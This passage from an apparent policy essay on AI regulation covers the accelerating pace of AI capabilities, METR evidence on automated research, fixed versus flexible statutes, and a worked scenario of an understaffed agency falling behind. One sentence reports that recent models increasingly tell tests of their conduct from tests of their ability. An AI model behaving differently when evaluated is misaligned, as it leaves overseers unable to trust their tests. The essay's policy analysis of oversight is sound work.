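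Reformers in 1990 could also act quickly while their opponents were in disarray, whereas the companies that AI legislators want to regulate are rich and well organized. A disaster might change that. Some of the works Hatz reviews describe the years after Hiroshima as a short period in which great powers seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb. A government that cannot pass a good bill now could still have one ready for such a period.

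### Rivals instead of a club

The prospect of joining the European Union gave governments an incentive to build courts and regulators. No organization offers membership in return for restraining AI developers, and international rivalry makes AI rules harder to maintain because a government that restrains its own developers may fear that it is helping another country's.

In one model that Hatz describes, investing in safety can increase the danger because competitors respond by deploying immature systems sooner. This risk is particularly serious when the competitors are closely matched. Governments also disagree about what they are guarding against. Nagar and Eaves contrast the United Arab Emirates, which has spent heavily on AI to industrialize, with Britain, whose AI Security Institute grew out of fears of large-scale harm.

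So legislators should not expect other countries to adopt their rules the way Estonia adopted Europe's. This weakens the case for duties that work only if every major power imposes them. Other measures can benefit a country whatever its rivals do. For example, a developer that protects its models against theft protects its country's lead in AI as well as the public.

Nuclear history offers some hope for agreement on AI oversight, but not for a quick one. Hatz cites the argument that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both had an interest in limiting further spread. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

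### How fast the target moves

A bankruptcy law drafted in 1991 applied to much the same kind of bankruptcy in 1996, but an AI law may apply to quite different systems within a year or two. The latest data suggest that the change in AI systems could be speeding up.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and all the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio could be between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan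 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

There are several reasons for doubt. Two broader indexes of model capabilities show no break at that date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he thinks this unlikely, and notes that the sample of code was small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the steep part of the line should not last, because that catch-up was a one-time gain.

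A separate inquiry, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found a smaller acceleration. It used internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

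The main alternative explanation, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist's running comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began this training, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures, while the fourth shows steady progress.

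An agency can plan for a pace of AI progress that doubles once and then holds steady. Planning would be much harder if the pace kept rising because each generation of models sped up work on the next. METR's explanation makes this continued acceleration more likely, and nostalgebraist's makes it less likely. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

Models are also improving unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models did better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. If they continue to lag on tasks that require judgment, research will still depend partly on people, and progress may slow to human speed.

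Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research differ by several years. In one extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company's models lead its research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A model in METR's *Notes*, published in February 2026 before most of these data existed, put 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032. An agency that began hiring now and took three years to become ready would be ready at the end of 2029, two years late under the first forecast and more than two years early under the second.

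Uncertainty about pace is another reason to keep technical details out of a statute, and it makes triggers harder to write. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that one kind of error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a legal duty that begins at a certain horizon could start almost five months too early or too late. An error of that size is tolerable for a reporting duty, but less so for a ban.

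The tests may also become less reliable. METR's *Notes* report that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their conduct from tests of their ability, often because the test environment looks fake. Polish managers could also falsify their accounts, but those accounts did not change depending on who read them.

Changes in AI affect the comparison as well as the law. Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy for AI may change faster than researchers can study it. Lessons from securities regulation fit companies that sell a product to customers, but they may fit much less well if AI systems begin to do most of the research to develop their successors.

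### Mistakes that reach every country

The transitions did lasting harm to many people, but each government's mistakes mainly hurt its own country, and other governments could see them and choose differently. Suppose each of 25 countries has an independent 10 percent chance of making a ruinous mistake. On average, 2.5 countries fail, and the rest can learn from them. If all 25 instead depend on one technology that has a 10 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but either no country fails or all of them do. If they all fail, there is no successful country left to learn from.

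Most AI harms are not both worldwide and irreversible. But if a few are, trial and error is riskier for them than the post-communist transitions suggest, because that evidence comes from countries that recovered from their mistakes. This favours early controls on those dangers.

An early rule may still not be worthwhile. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that lock-in makes the timing of regulation matter as much as its content. Yet Paz also expects companies to redesign products around fixed risk classes, moving harm elsewhere without reducing it. The first claim is a reason to act early, but the second is a reason to be wary of the fixed classes that early laws usually contain. Both claims are theoretical, and Paz does not estimate how often either effect occurs.

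An early rule could also do irreversible harm, for instance by giving a government surveillance powers that it never gives up. So legislators who argue for an early rule on the grounds that some steps can't be undone should be able to name the step they fear and explain how their rule would prevent it.

### Double the pace and three years to hire

Suppose a parliament passes an AI law today and its new agency needs three years to hire and train enough specialists. The best model has a time horizon of ten hours, and the law's drafters expect time horizons to double every seven months, but they double every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's estimate of the doubling time for recent models changed by that much, so such a surprise is realistic.

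| Time since the law passed | Horizon the drafters expected | Horizon at double the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 year | 33 hours | 108 hours |
| 2 years | 108 hours | 1,160 hours |
| 3 years | 353 hours | 12,500 hours |

The drafters expected that after three years models would be able to do tasks that take a person about nine weeks, but the models could do tasks that take six years. Doubling the pace much more than doubles the change, because growth compounds. The six-year figure should not be taken literally, since nobody has a good test with tasks that long, but the lack of such a test would be a problem for the agency too.

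Suppose a detailed code lists five dangerous abilities, with a test and a pass mark for each, all designed for models with a ten-hour horizon. Within a year, models reach the level the drafters expected after two. Some tests now flag every new model, so they no longer help anyone decide which ones need attention, and other dangers are missing from the list. The law lets the agency rewrite the tests, but the people who could do so have not yet joined it, so in practice the code is rigid.

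A slow build-up works little better. Say the law requires incident reports in the first year, audits in the second and licences in the third, with each stage based on evidence from the one before. The first year's reports concern models with horizons of up to 108 hours. By the time the audits based on them have run for a year, the horizon is over 1,000 hours, so the government is learning about systems that companies have already replaced. This resembles the earlier example of a pilot that yields no useful information, while the cost of extending the rules keeps rising.

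Several measures still work because they need few specialists and do not depend on what models can do:

- developers report serious incidents and keep records of their tests;
- officials have a legal right to see those records;
- employees can report dangers without losing their jobs;
- companies protect their most capable models against theft;
- a minister or judge can order a halt in an emergency.

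Even these need some staff, so the agency would have to start with a handful of experts on loan and rely on outside evaluators. AI might help read the reports, but METR's experience suggests that AI could not yet design the agency's tests.

The law also has to settle what happens when the agency has not answered an application. Suppose developers must get approval for each new model and submit twelve in a year, but the half-trained staff can properly examine only four. If silence counts as approval, eight models are released unexamined. If it counts as refusal, eight wait, and progress slows to the pace of the agency's reviews. Developers would then press the agency to approve models it did not understand, or would release them abroad. As a compromise, the law could approve a model automatically only if it were no more capable than those already available. The staff could then concentrate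 on the models most likely to bring new dangers, though someone would still have to measure each model's capabilities.

Some AI developers have considered a voluntary version of the same idea. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and agree not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, so that oversight could keep up with the technology. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supported shared measures, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model gains from later training. Techkoll reports that Kaplan had observed large gains in ability from such training with almost no change in loss. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss while its models became far more capable. The limits would also need other measures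 and someone outside the companies to check them, and they would not bind competitors who hadn't agreed to them.
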